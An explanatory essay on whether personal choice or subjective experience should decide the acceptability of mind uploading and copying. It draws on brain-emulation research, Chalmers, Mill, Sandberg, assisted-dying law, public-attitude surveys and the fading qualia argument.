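# Personal choice and subjective experience as grounds for accepting mind uploading and copying

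## What are uploading and copying, and what would it mean to accept them?

Mind uploading is a hypothetical procedure that scans a person's brain in enough detail to run its processes on a computer. The result is called an upload, or whole brain emulation. If the procedure worked, the upload would remember the person's life and would talk and choose as the person would. Copying is broader than uploading. Because a scan is data, the same scan could start two uploads as easily as one, and philosophers also discuss biological duplicates, such as a second body assembled molecule by molecule from new matter. In all these cases, the person scanned is the original, and whatever is made from the scan is a copy.

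No one has uploaded a human being or is close to doing so, but people disagree about whether it would be acceptable. Some start from self-determination, a person's authority over their own body and life, and conclude that anyone who wants an upload should be free to have one. Others start from subjective experience and fear that an upload would have none, or that the procedure would end the experience of the person who asked for it. How much these positions conflict depends on what the procedure involves and what accepting it means.

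### The procedure and its three forms

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides brain emulation into recording what a brain does, mapping its structure, and running a model of it inside a body. For recording, which requires a living brain, researchers insert electrodes, or make neurons glow when active and watch them through a microscope, to learn which cells fire and when. To map a brain after death, they preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every section with an electron microscope. Software then aligns the images and traces each neuron through them, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

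Modellers turn the map into a running simulation. They give each neuron a mathematical description, which can be as simple as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, or detailed enough to model the cell's ion channels. They tune the simulation until its activity matches the recordings. Finally, they connect it to a robot or to a simulated body in a virtual world, so that it can receive sights and sounds and control movement.

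Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes, at some chosen level of detail, and call a model that matches only the outputs a "simulation". Uploading here means emulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions convincingly, but if a friend asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, its answer would most likely be made up. A true emulation would contain the trace of the memory, or would report that there was none.

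In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes three forms of uploading, which differ in what happens to the original brain. In destructive uploading, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians freeze it, analyse it layer by layer and load the record into a computer. Chalmers says many people expect this form to be feasible first.

A non-destructive upload would leave the brain alive, so the original and the copy would both exist afterwards. It would require a scanner that works from outside the skull, as functional MRI does, but can record single synapses, the contact points between neurons. Chalmers saw no sign that such technology was coming soon, and Zanichelli and colleagues still describe mapping a connectome as inherently destructive.

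Gradual replacement proceeds neuron by neuron instead of using a single scan. In the version Chalmers discusses, tiny devices enter the brain, and each attaches itself to one neuron, learns to imitate it, and takes its place. The process repeats until no biological neurons remain. The person stays awake throughout and, if every device works perfectly, need not notice anything. This too is a thought experiment for now.

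### How far the science has come

Complete maps at the level of synapses exist only for small animals. Researchers have about ten for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, and several for the fruit fly. The largest covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fly, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published it on 3 September 2026 in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Januszewski and Jain (2026), whose team at Google worked on the map, write in *A connectomics milestone* that it took a decade of collaboration. They expect maps of a fully proofread zebrafish brain and a portion of the mouse brain to follow, but call modelling the human brain "out of reach". It has 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the fly map.

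Researchers have mapped only samples of larger animals' brains. The largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain listed by Zanichelli and colleagues was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. Researchers have also imaged about a cubic millimetre of human cortex, roughly 0.00007% of the whole brain, and at the time of the survey they had fully proofread 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Costs have fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map to around $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping one human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion. The images would fill more than two zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

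Money and storage may be the easier problems, because a wiring map does not determine how the brain behaves. After hobbyists used the male fly map to make virtual flies play video games, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". The map gives the number of connections between two neurons, but not how strong each connection is, how long a signal takes to cross it, or the electrical properties of the cells. One influential fly model, published in 2024 by a group led by Philip Shiu, fills the gap by giving every neuron the same properties and scaling all the connections by a single constant, which the researchers found by trial and error. The model still reproduces some simple behaviours.

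His verdict also fits the year's most publicised attempt. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems announced that it had joined a complete emulation of a fly brain to a virtual body and planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years, as The Decoder reported in *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is much more modest. The virtual fly walks to food, stops to groom and eats, but its brain is the simplified model built by Shiu's group. Shiu worked on the Eon project and also co-authored the *State of Brain Emulation* survey. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from brain to body. The virtual fly uses a handful of them to steer ready-made controllers that had learned to imitate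 a walking fly, and the team set the strength of each signal by hand. The virtual fly's vision hardly affects its behaviour yet.

Emulating a human brain would therefore take much more than a bigger map. No one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once, even in the worm. In mice the record is about a million cells, roughly 1% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to keep whole-brain recordings of mammals extremely difficult. Researchers would therefore have to infer how human neurons behave from how they look, which nobody can yet do reliably. They also don't know which details an emulation needs, though candidates include glial cells (the brain's non-neuronal cells), hormones and individual proteins. Computer clusters have already run networks approaching the size of a human brain, but these used simplified neurons, so their size alone is little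 evidence that a brain can be emulated.

For now, a dying person can only have their brain preserved, in the hope that somebody will scan it later. According to the 2024 review *Structural brain preservation*, only one technique, chemical fixation followed by cold storage, had been shown to keep a mammal's connectome intact. A preprint on pig brains now proposes a protocol that doctors could use on terminally ill patients after physician-assisted death, provided they start pumping preservative through the blood vessels quickly enough. Future Timeline (2026) summarised the work and saw an ethical risk in hopes of "revival" that go beyond what the science supports. The company Nectome sells preservation, so far only in Oregon, according to its 2026 post *Less Dead*.

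How soon a brain is preserved after death matters a great deal. The case report *Organ donation and brain preservation after assisted dying* describes a woman whose autopsy took place 20 hours after her death. Pathologists could still see synapses in a sample of her brain under an electron microscope, but the surrounding tissue was full of cavities. Even for a perfectly preserved brain, there are no recordings of its activity unless someone made them while the person was alive.

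### Will it be conscious, and will it be me?

Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality from their survey. A technically perfect upload would still leave both matters open. Chalmers divides the worry "will I survive?" into whether an uploaded version of me will be conscious and whether it will be me.

Chalmers uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, or what it is like from the inside to see, hear, feel and think. A thermostat registers the temperature, but presumably there is nothing it is like to be one. The worry is that an upload might be non-conscious, answering every question as the original would, and even complaining of headaches, while feeling nothing. Chalmers expects a good enough upload to be conscious, though he grants that no theory of which systems have experience is close to being generally accepted. If he is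 wrong, someone who leaves behind only an upload has arguably ceased to exist.

Even if he is right, the question of identity remains. Chalmers illustrates this with a twin who matches you molecule for molecule and has experiences exactly like yours. If someone killed you and spared the twin, you would still be dead. Having the same kind of mind therefore does not make someone the same person, so an upload could be conscious and still be a new person who remembers your childhood. Philosophers who think that survival consists in the continuation of memory and character will tend to say that you survive a destructive upload, while those who think it requires the same living brain will say that you die.

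A third notion is that of a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. For example, someone who kicks a dog wrongs the dog itself, whereas someone who smashes a car wrongs its owner. Many people think the capacity for experience makes a being a moral patient, because a being that can suffer has a stake in how others treat it. Whether an upload is a moral patient does not depend on whether it is the same person as the original, since a conscious upload could feel pain even if it were nobody's continuation.

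### Four things "accepting" can mean

A person who says that uploading is acceptable may have any of these in mind:

- permitting the procedure, that is, holding that neither the law nor the medical profession should stop someone who wants it;
- choosing it for oneself;
- judging its outcome good, for the original or for anyone else;
- treating the result as a person, with a person's claims to protection and respect.

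Someone can accept uploading in one sense and reject it in another. A libertarian might permit uploading while believing that everyone who chooses it is committing suicide. Someone else might want the procedure banned but still insist that nobody may delete an upload once it is running.

Some evidence suggests that physicians separate permitting a procedure from believing it will work, although it concerns preservation and not uploading itself. In a survey covered by the medical information service epocrates, 27.9% of physicians found it somewhat or very plausible that preservation could eventually allow some form of revival, and 47.0% found it implausible. Yet 58.1% considered preservation compatible with compassionate, patient-centred care. If both figures cover the same respondents, at least three in ten considered preservation compatible with such care without rating revival as plausible.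 Compatibility with good care is a weaker standard than a legal right, but these physicians evidently did not require proof that the procedure would work.

Self-determination is mainly a reason to permit uploading and copying. If people have authority over their own lives, others should not interfere, even if they think the plan is foolish. Adults may, for example, refuse an operation that would save their lives. But this authority does not help a person decide whether to upload. Someone who knows the choice is hers still does not know whether she would wake up afterwards, which is likely to be what she most wants to know. Chalmers leans towards thinking that he would survive a destructive upload, but says he would hesitate before undergoing one.

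Judging the outcome good depends on experience in much the same way. If the upload feels nothing, nobody is enjoying the life it cheerfully describes. The outcome might still have some value, since the upload could finish a book or keep a widower company, but it would lack the value that most people who hope to be uploaded want.

Treating the result as a person concerns the upload, and the original's right to decide about her own body does not settle what others owe to it. Chalmers imagines a man called Dave who goes through a non-destructive upload and is then both BioDave, in the old body, and DigiDave, in the computer. Chalmers finds it natural to say that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, and adds that DigiDave "presumably has some rights". That remark seems right largely because DigiDave is conscious in the story.

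The division is imperfect. Experience has some bearing on whether to permit destructive uploading, because a legislator has reason to ask whether it kills people and whether it creates beings who can suffer. Self-determination may also have some bearing on how to treat an upload, since some philosophers hold that an upload that makes its own choices could have a claim to respect even if it had no experience.

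### Ann

Ann is 70, mentally competent and terminally ill. A clinic offers her a destructive upload. Its staff would preserve her brain, scan it in a way that destroys it, and then start the upload on a computer. The engineering does not work today, but suppose that it does, and that the upload will remember Ann's life and speak and decide as she would. No one can tell her with certainty whether the upload will have experiences or whether it will be her.

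Someone who reasons from self-determination will ask whether Ann understands what the clinic is offering and what it cannot promise, and whether her family or the clinic is pressuring her. They will also ask whether her authority over her own body and life extends to a procedure that destroys her brain, and whether anyone else has a strong enough reason to stop her.

Someone who reasons from experience will ask whether the upload will have subjective experience. If so, they will ask whether Ann's own experience continues in the upload or ends with her brain while someone else's begins. They will also ask what the clinic and her family would then owe to the one who wakes up.

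## Is a person's own choice enough to make uploading permissible?

If Ann wants the upload, the argument for letting her have it takes four steps:

1. Competent adults have authority over their own bodies and lives, even when they choose badly.
2. Uploading mainly concerns the person who chooses it.
3. That person can give informed consent to it.
4. Therefore nobody else may forbid it.

If the argument succeeds, it shows only that Ann is permitted to upload. Uploading could still be a terrible mistake, and nobody would be obliged to pay for it.

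### Authority over one's own body

The best-known defence of the starting point is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, not for her own physical or moral good. Friends may warn her or plead with her, but they may not stop her. Mill knew that people often choose badly, but he thought outsiders would usually choose worse for them, because even an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can.

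Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, have extended this authority from keeping one's body to changing it. In *Morphological Freedom*, Sandberg (2001) derives the right to change one's body from the right to life and the right to seek happiness. People need the freedom to act in order to survive and flourish. Whoever controls a person's body can control everything else that person does, so this freedom requires a right to one's own body. That right includes altering the body, because a person's happiness may depend on a bodily change. Sandberg extends the right to the brain, arguing that freedom of thought must cover brain activity if it means anything, and that a ban on changing the brain's structure would keep people from states of mind they could otherwise reach.

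Morphological freedom is a negative right, so others may not prevent a change or force one on anybody, but they need not help with it. Sandberg also argues on practical grounds that individuals should make such decisions, because a person's mistakes mostly harm herself, whereas a government imposes its mistakes on everyone.

A blog essay with almost the same title, *Morphological freedom* (2006), objects that the derivation draws too strong a conclusion from too weak a premise. Nearly everyone feels that their body is their own, but that feeling does not determine their legal entitlements. The objection has some force here, since someone could accept all of Sandberg's examples, which include hair dye, antibiotics and sex changes, without accepting that a clinic may dismantle a living woman's brain.

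It is also unclear whether a destructive upload counts as self-modification, because that depends on whether Ann survives it. If she does, she has undergone a more radical change than anyone has undergone so far. If she doesn't, a right to modify herself doesn't cover the upload, and she needs a right to end her life and a right to leave a successor. Sandberg lists euthanasia among the issues that the right to one's body should settle, so he could presumably allow the upload in either case. Someone who defends plastic surgery but opposes assisted dying must first decide whether Ann survives, or whether she is entitled to answer that question herself.

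### Who else does uploading concern?

Ann's choice to upload also affects the upload, which has to live with the result. The claim that uploading mainly concerns the chooser looks plausible only while one thinks of Ann before the procedure. If the upload is conscious and is not Ann, she has brought a new being into existence in a condition it never agreed to. This is hard to deny when the upload is non-destructive, even for those who think the upload has some claim to be Ann, because two beings now exist where there was one.

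*On Liberty* itself contains a standard for such cases. Mill called having children one of the most responsible actions in human life rather than a private matter, and thought it a crime against the child to create it without at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence. Early uploads might well fail that test. A model with a few badly tuned parameters could be confused or in constant pain, and engineers who do not yet know which details of the brain matter could not rule this out in advance.

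The comparison with children also shows the objection's limits. No child consents to being born, yet people conclude that parents have duties, and few conclude that the state may forbid reproduction. Likewise, the existence of a second being gives others a reason to set conditions on uploading, such as testing simpler emulations first or setting aside money to keep the upload running, but it does not by itself give them a reason to forbid every upload. Whether Ann's signature could bind the upload is a separate question.

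Uploading can also affect people other than the upload. Mill allowed society to step in when someone's private conduct makes them fail a definite obligation to another person, so a father of small children would have a weaker claim to choose uploading than Ann at 70. Sloat, in *Why Morphological Freedom Is a Fantasy*, makes a broader objection to Sandberg's view, arguing that unlimited freedom to modify bodies could endanger future generations. Sandberg grants that people have obligations to one another but denies that these can ever override the basic right. Mill would not have gone so far, because he protected personal choice only up to the point of serious harm to others. Anyone who relies on *On Liberty* therefore has to consider the consequences for others before calling the choice Ann's own affair.

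### Can consent be informed when nobody knows the outcome?

In medicine, consent is informed when a competent patient has received the relevant facts, understands them and decides freely. The clinic does not know whether Ann will still exist after the upload, which is the fact that matters most to her.

*Transformative Experience* (2014), by the philosopher L. A. Paul, examines related choices. Some experiences teach a person something she could not have learned any other way, as a first taste of durian does. Some also change what she cares about. Having a child can do both, and so would becoming a vampire, Paul's invented example. People normally make large personal decisions by imagining and comparing what each outcome would be like for them, but they can't do this before a transformative experience. Nor can they rely on those who have gone first, because even if every vampire reports being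 delighted, each is judging by a vampire's tastes.

Paul proposes choosing instead by whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, whatever it turns out to be. This suits parenthood better than uploading, because a new parent can count on being around to make the discovery. On some views of survival and consciousness, Ann's upload would not be conscious or would be someone else, so she can't count on discovering anything.

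Defenders of uploading can reply that patients already consent under deep uncertainty. Volunteers take drugs that no human has taken before, and every kind of operation had a first patient. The doctors owe these patients an honest account of what they know and don't know, and the patients take the risk. Mill similarly argued that a bystander may seize a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge if the man doesn't know about the danger and there is no time to warn him, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the harm is only possible and the man knows about it, the decision is his.

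The reply seems right as far as it goes. Paul's argument is about how to choose rationally, so it does not defeat the reply. A state that lets people have children without knowing what parenthood will be like for them has no obvious grounds for demanding more of Ann.

Uploading differs from a risky operation, however, because surgeons can learn the odds of survival from their results. After fifty operations, they can tell the next patient how many of the fifty survived. After fifty destructive uploads, the clinic would have fifty uploads who all remember signing the form and report having woken up, whether or not anyone had survived. More cases would improve the engineering but wouldn't resolve this uncertainty. Ann can therefore consent to the gamble, provided the clinic tells her that nobody knows the odds. If the clinic promised that she would wake up in the computer, her consent would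 be defective, even if the promise happened to be true.

How much life a person risks also matters. Ann would die within months anyway, but a healthy man of thirty who signs the same form with the same understanding risks perhaps fifty years. Under the four-step argument, they have an equal right to sign, and many people will see that as a reason to doubt the argument.

### If a destructive upload is death, does the law allow it?

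A cautious legislator might assume that a destructive upload kills the person, which would make the law on assisted dying the closest existing law. In *Assisted dying laws multiply*, Nugent (2026) counts 28 places that legalised assisted dying in the past ten years, compared with ten in the twenty years before. But in November 2025, more than 53% of voters in a Slovenian referendum rejected an assisted dying law that parliament had passed, according to *Asistovanou sebevraždu povoluje jen několik zemí, podobně jako eutanazii* (2026) in the Czech magazine Týden.

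The laws differ in who may perform the final act. In euthanasia a doctor gives the lethal drug, whereas in assisted suicide the patient takes it. Playtech's *Care este diferența dintre eutanasie și sinuciderea asistată* lists the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg and Spain as the EU states with laws in force that allow euthanasia, and Germany, Austria and Italy among those that accept only assisted suicide. France has since adopted a mixed system, described in Capital's *Șase țări au făcut pasul pe care multe state încă îl evită* (2026).

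| Place | Who performs the final act | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Doctor or patient | People with unbearable suffering and no prospect of improvement |
| Belgium | Doctor | People with a serious, incurable condition and constant, unbearable suffering |
| France | Patient, or a health professional if the patient physically cannot | Adult citizens and long-term residents with a serious, incurable illness at an advanced or terminal stage, and physical suffering that is unbearable or resists treatment |
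| Oregon | Patient | Adults with a terminal illness and about six months to live |
| Switzerland | Patient | Competent people; the criminal law names no illness but punishes helpers with selfish motives |
| Germany | Patient | People who decide freely; a 2020 court ruling did not limit the right to terminal illness |

The French law appeared in the official gazette on 19 August 2026, but the government still had to issue decrees before doctors could apply it, according to iefimerida's *Γαλλία*. Euthanasia remains a crime in the Netherlands, according to *Francia se suma al mapa de la muerte asistida* (2026) in the Dominican newspaper Diario Libre. Doctors there escape punishment only if they meet six criteria, one of which is that no reasonable alternative exists.

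These laws cover doctors who give or supply a lethal drug, so none would cover a clinic that killed Ann by slicing her brain to scan it. Where only the patient may perform the final act, the clinic would also break that rule. Perhaps Ann could start the machine herself, but a court would have to read the law generously to treat that as equivalent to swallowing a drug.

She could avoid the difficulty by dying before the scan. She would take a prescribed drug, staff would preserve her brain immediately after her death, and the scan would follow whenever the technology existed. Nectome has considered this combination since at least 2018, when it hoped to try its service on a terminally ill person planning a doctor-assisted suicide, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*. In a news report that Prisco (2026) reposted in *Huge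 leap for brain preservation*, Nectome's Borys Wróbel says clients would donate their brains and bodies for research and the company would keep them essentially indefinitely. Legally, this is an assisted death followed by a body donation.

Ann might therefore be able to complete the first half of a destructive upload today in Oregon, where her diagnosis would be enough. In France she would also have to be suffering physically. The law is still unsettled. Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026) reports ethicists' warnings that pairing assisted dying with a commercial service could test the intent of Oregon's law and raise problems of consent. Researchers who surveyed physicians, in work covered by epocrates, also say the law is unclear about what doctors may do to a patient before death to prepare for preservation.

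People with early dementia would fare worse. They have a strong reason to want the scan soon, before the disease destroys the memories the scan is supposed to capture. Laws that require an advanced illness would let them die only when it was too late to capture those memories, and by then they might no longer be competent to ask. Derecho Morir Dignamente's *Revista de prensa internacional (septiembre 2026)* (2026) reports first steps in Belgium towards requests for euthanasia by living will. Such requests could help people who lose competence, but would not let them die any sooner.

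The healthy thirty-year-old would qualify under almost none of these laws. Germany's comes closest to covering him, because its constitutional court based the right to die on a person's free decision. Swiss law might also let him die, but a company that sold uploads for profit would have trouble showing that it acted unselfishly.

Legislators elsewhere have required illness or suffering as well as a free request before permitting assisted dying. Nugent observes that appeals to autonomy are more persuasive when the person is already dying. Some countries are considering wider criteria. Canada has set 17 March 2027 as the date for admitting people whose only condition is a mental illness, although a parliamentary committee has recommended against it, according to *The Rip Current of Assisted Suicide* in the conservative outlet The Western Journal. Applicants would still need to have a medical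 condition.

The comparison with assisted dying has a weakness from Ann's point of view. She wants to live, and has picked the one procedure she thinks might let her. Yet she could qualify under assisted-dying law only if she were described as someone who seeks death.

### What the public approves, and why

Psychologists have studied how people with no stake in the philosophy judge uploading. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology*, Laakasuo, Drosinou and colleagues (2018) ran four studies with 952 participants: 268 Americans recruited online, two groups of 160 and 221 people at a public library in Finland, and 303 members of Finnish student associations. Everyone read a story about a scientist who sends tiny machines into his brain to replace his neurons one by one and copy each one's function to a computer. His body then collapses and he wakes up in the computer.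 Participants rated his action on items such as whether it was immoral and whether he deserved punishment.

Two of the studies were experiments. In one, the researchers randomly varied whether the scientist ended up in a computer, an android, a chimpanzee or an artificial brain. In the other, they varied whether his heart stopped along with his brain activity, and whether the story described how he felt afterwards. None of these changes had a detectable effect on the ratings. The second experiment only partly tests whether death matters to people, since his brain activity stopped in both versions.

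Readers' own traits did predict the ratings. People who cared more about purity, judging acts partly by whether they are degrading or unnatural, condemned the scientist more in all four studies. So did people who are easily disgusted by sexual matters, in the two studies that analysed it. Fear of germs and disease made no difference. Science fiction enthusiasts tended to be more approving. These are modest correlations. Among the students, purity, sexual disgust and enthusiasm for science fiction together accounted for about 9% of the variation in the ratings.

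Nobody has a good explanation of the link with sexual disgust. In *Science fiction enthusiasts have a positive attitude brain uploading* (2018), a summary from the University of Helsinki, Laakasuo suggested that people may be reacting to a technology that makes sexual reproduction obsolete, because digital minds could multiply by dividing, like amoebas. He later said in PsyPost's *The dark personality trait known as Machiavellianism predicts support for mind upload* that his group kept finding the same link but could not make sense of it.

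Laakasuo and colleagues report that people who condemn suicide were more accepting of uploading, and infer that the public does not regard uploading as a kind of suicide. This result bears directly on the comparison with assisted dying, but it is doubtful. The researchers also state that high scores on their suicide scale mean approval of suicide. If that is correct, the positive association they found shows the opposite, that people who accept suicide are also more willing to accept uploading. Either way, the association disappeared once the researchers took moral values such as purity into account.

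*Would you exchange your soul for immortality* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023), a later survey of 1,007 people, used a similar story and measured approval on a scale from 1 to 7. Average approval was 4.58 among people who believe that nothing survives death, 4.21 among the undecided and 3.91 among believers in an afterlife, all close to the scale's midpoint of 4. People who felt strongly that their own lives matter approved somewhat less.

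These findings support the argument from self-determination less than one might expect. Mill held that if most people in a country find eating pork disgusting, their disgust, however sincere, gives them no right to ban it. He would say the same about uploading if people condemn it because it feels impure. But the findings don't show that this feeling is their only reason, and people can be disgusted by something that is also dangerous. Every participant also read that the scientist woke up in the computer, so they were judging a successful upload, while Ann has no assurance that hers would succeed.

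*Our Futures in Mind Uploading* (Thornton, Lang and colleagues, 2024) came closer to her situation. The researchers built a website called "Afterlives", which used clips from a television comedy and a video game to tell the stories of two uploaded characters, and asked visitors questions. The 128 participants spent an average of 71 minutes on it. Of these, 38% said they would upload if their body were dying, compared with just over a quarter of 82 people in a 2020 survey. The researchers speak of growing favour, but the figures can't establish a trend because both samples were small, there was no control group, and the video clips may have swayed the later participants.

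Participants found being there for loved ones after death by far the most appealing feature of uploading. Most were troubled that an upload might not truly be them, and only 28% would accept surviving as a copy. They worried most about mental abuse or torture. When they compared living forever with a limited extension whose length they could set, 41% preferred the extension, many because they wanted to decide when it ended. Several feared that immortality would leave them no option to die.

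### Selling oneself into slavery

That fear resembles a limit that Mill himself placed on free choice. He argued in *On Liberty* that freedom does not include the freedom to give it up, so the law should not enforce a contract by which a man sells himself as a slave. Society normally respects a person's choices for the sake of his liberty, but a man who sells himself gives up all further use of that liberty in a single act, which removes the reason for respecting the sale.

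Read broadly, Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery would rule out any choice that ends all later choices, including a destructive upload that kills. It would then also rule out assisted dying, and perhaps even a soldier's decision to throw himself on a grenade. Mill does not discuss suicide in *On Liberty*, and his readers disagree about what he should have said. A narrower reading seems better, on which slavery is wrong because the slave still has wishes of his own but is governed by another person's will. Someone who dies also loses his liberty, but he does not come under another person's control.

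On this reading, uploading is not slavery in itself. If the upload is Ann and she controls her own affairs, including the power to have herself switched off, she may have more freedom than she had in her sickbed. If nobody is there after the procedure, her case belongs with assisted dying. But if the upload is Ann and runs on the clinic's computers on the clinic's terms, the clinic could pause her, set her to work, refuse to delete her, or even edit her so that she no longer minded. Sandberg restricts his defence of morphological freedom to informed, consenting adults, and says consent becomes problematic in cases such as deliberate changes to the brain's motivational systems. An upload would be exposed to such changes at any moment.

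Ann should not be able to agree to this, however clear her mind. The remedy is a law that permits uploading but voids any contract terms that give away control over the upload or its right to stop. Such a law would first have to recognise uploads as holders of rights, which no country has yet had reason to do. Until one does, a conscious upload would be at the mercy of whoever owns the hardware, and Mill's argument gives others a good reason to delay a procedure they could not otherwise forbid.

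### When others upload first

So far we have considered only Ann's choice. Suppose instead that uploads are common and good at their work. They don't sleep or fall ill, and a company that needs a hundred accountants can copy one. The economist Robin Hanson describes such a world in *The Age of Em* (2016). He expects competition among copies to push wages down towards the cost of running the hardware, far below what a human needs to live. People with biological brains would have to live on investments or charity.

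In that world, a man who refuses to upload loses his income but remains free in Sandberg's sense. Morphological freedom includes the right not to change, and nobody forces him to upload. If he gives in to keep his income, his consent form will look exactly like Ann's.

Sandberg sees a similar danger from governments. He imagines an official who wants to save money by curing disabled people, some of whom do not want the cure. He argues that a ban on forced treatment would not be enough to protect them, because the official could still call them irresponsible and a waste of public money. They would also need protection against discrimination. He is less worried about markets. He expects that a society that values diversity will always include people who decline the popular option, and that prices will fall until anyone can afford the technology. Neither point helps the man who has lost his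 job, and cheap uploading would, if anything, increase the pressure on him.

A man who believes that a destructive upload would kill him, but who would be destitute if he refused it, is under pressure that would worry any doctor judging whether his consent was free. One objection is that technology has always put economic pressure on people who refuse it. A person who refuses to learn to read or use a telephone also loses work, and nobody says that literate people coerced him. But the stakes are much lower in those cases, because he doesn't have to accept what he believes is death in order to work.

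A worker who uploads out of fear for his job might lose it anyway. Hanson expects most working copies to descend from a small number of unusually productive people, since an employer who can copy the best accountant has little use for an average one. If so, most people who uploaded for that reason would have taken the risk and still lost their jobs.

None of this counts against Ann's choice. She is retired and dying, so her upload would take nobody's job. The pressure comes from employers copying uploads in large numbers. A government could relieve it by limiting such copying or by guaranteeing an income to people who don't upload, without restricting what Ann may do with her brain.

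## Why might experience matter more than choice, and would an upload have any?

Suppose nobody has a good enough reason to stop Ann. She still has to decide what the upload is worth to her. People who put experience first argue as follows:

1. A life can be good for the person who leads it only if she has experiences.
2. A non-conscious upload has no experiences.
3. Ann wants the upload because she wants more of a life that is good for her.
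4. Therefore, if the upload is non-conscious, it gives her nothing she wanted, and the scan costs her the time she had left.

Chalmers comes close to the first premise. He writes that if anything of a person survives in a non-conscious upload, it is at best a "zombified existence" with far less meaning and value. That leaves room for some value, and some philosophers think that experience is only part of what makes a life go well. Their standard example is a woman whose husband deceives her for forty years without her ever finding out. Her life seems worse for it, although she never feels the difference. But she does have experiences, so the example shows only that pleasant experience is not enough for a good life, not that a life could be good without any experience.

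The argument applies only to people who upload in order to go on living. If Ann uploaded for that reason and the upload were not conscious, her choice would defeat its purpose. Her friends would not get the kind of warning that someone who regrets emigrating can send home, because the upload would tell them that everything had gone well, and no one would find out otherwise.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has imagined a similar failure on the scale of a whole society, one that is rich and technologically advanced but in which nobody is conscious or has any welfare that matters morally. He calls it "a Disneyland with no children". If uploads feel nothing, a population that uploaded one by one could become such a society. Everyone would have consented freely, and nobody would have violated any liberty that Mill defended, but no one would be left to benefit from the wealth.

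### No experience, or somebody else's

Ann's plan could also fail if the upload is conscious but somebody else, and her own experience ended with her brain. Ann may see this as just as bad as a non-conscious upload, although everyone else would then have a new being to consider.

Gubrud, a physicist and long-standing critic of uploading, raises the worry about the original in a guest post on the blog Futurisms. He criticizes a story by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a robot surgeon replaces a brain with a simulation, a few neurons at a time, until the skull is empty. Moravec claims that the patient never loses consciousness or even her train of thought. Gubrud accepts that nobody would miss a few neurons, since thousands die every day. But he argues that a person also wouldn't notice a bomb that killed her by destroying all her neurons faster than signals can travel between them.

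Failing to notice a loss therefore doesn't prove that a person has survived. It doesn't prove that her experience has continued either, since someone who experiences nothing cannot notice that her experience has stopped. The best-known argument that uploads would be conscious avoids this problem by considering people whose brains are only partly artificial, who should still be able to notice a change.

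### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, defends organisational invariance, the principle that if one system has experiences, any other system with the same functional organisation has exactly the same experiences, whatever it is made of. A system's functional organisation consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's state depends on the other parts and on outside input. The description of this organisation must be detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. For a brain, he thinks the level of neurons is probably sufficient.

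Biological theorists of consciousness reject the principle because they think experience needs living tissue or a particular chemistry. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that they are right and tries to derive an unbelievable conclusion. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, "qualia".

1. Suppose that a silicon duplicate of a person's brain, with the same organisation, has no experience.
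2. Between the person and the duplicate lies a series of brains, each with one more neuron replaced by a chip that does the same job.
3. Experience is present at one end of the series and absent at the other, so it either vanishes at a single step or fades along the way.
4. It is very unlikely to vanish at a single step.
5. If it fades, then somewhere in the middle is a rational, conscious person who is wrong about almost everything she experiences, which is also very unlikely.
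6. So the supposition is probably false, and the duplicate has experience.

The second premise requires a chip that can do a neuron's job. If no chip can, because neurons do something that no computer can calculate, then exact silicon duplicates are impossible, and the principle doesn't cover inexact ones. Ann's clinic could then sell only inexact duplicates, so the principle couldn't reassure her.

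Chalmers supports the fourth premise by arguing that if replacing a single neuron could eliminate a whole field of experience, researchers could switch that field on and off by swapping the neuron and its chip back and forth. They could even narrow the difference down to a few molecules. No known fundamental law of nature includes such a jump. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, points out that the switching may be less absurd than it sounds. Some psychologists take seriously the idea that ordinary experience comes in separate frames with gaps between them, which nobody notices because nobody is conscious during a gap.

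Most of the debate concerns the fifth premise. Chalmers imagines Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms, complains about the noise and says that his head is throbbing, just as he would with all his neurons. If his experience has faded, he sees tepid pink, hears a distant rumble and feels the mildest twinge. He would then be mistaken about all these experiences and could never find out, even though he is sane and attentive and reasons as well as anyone.

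The philosopher John Searle imagines the same patient differently. As chips replace her neurons, she realises that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly report a red object. In his version, she understands her experience correctly but has lost control of her speech. Chalmers replies that the new thought, "I'm going blind", would have to occur somewhere in the brain, and there is no place for it, because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before and Searle would hardly want to attribute her panic to the chips.

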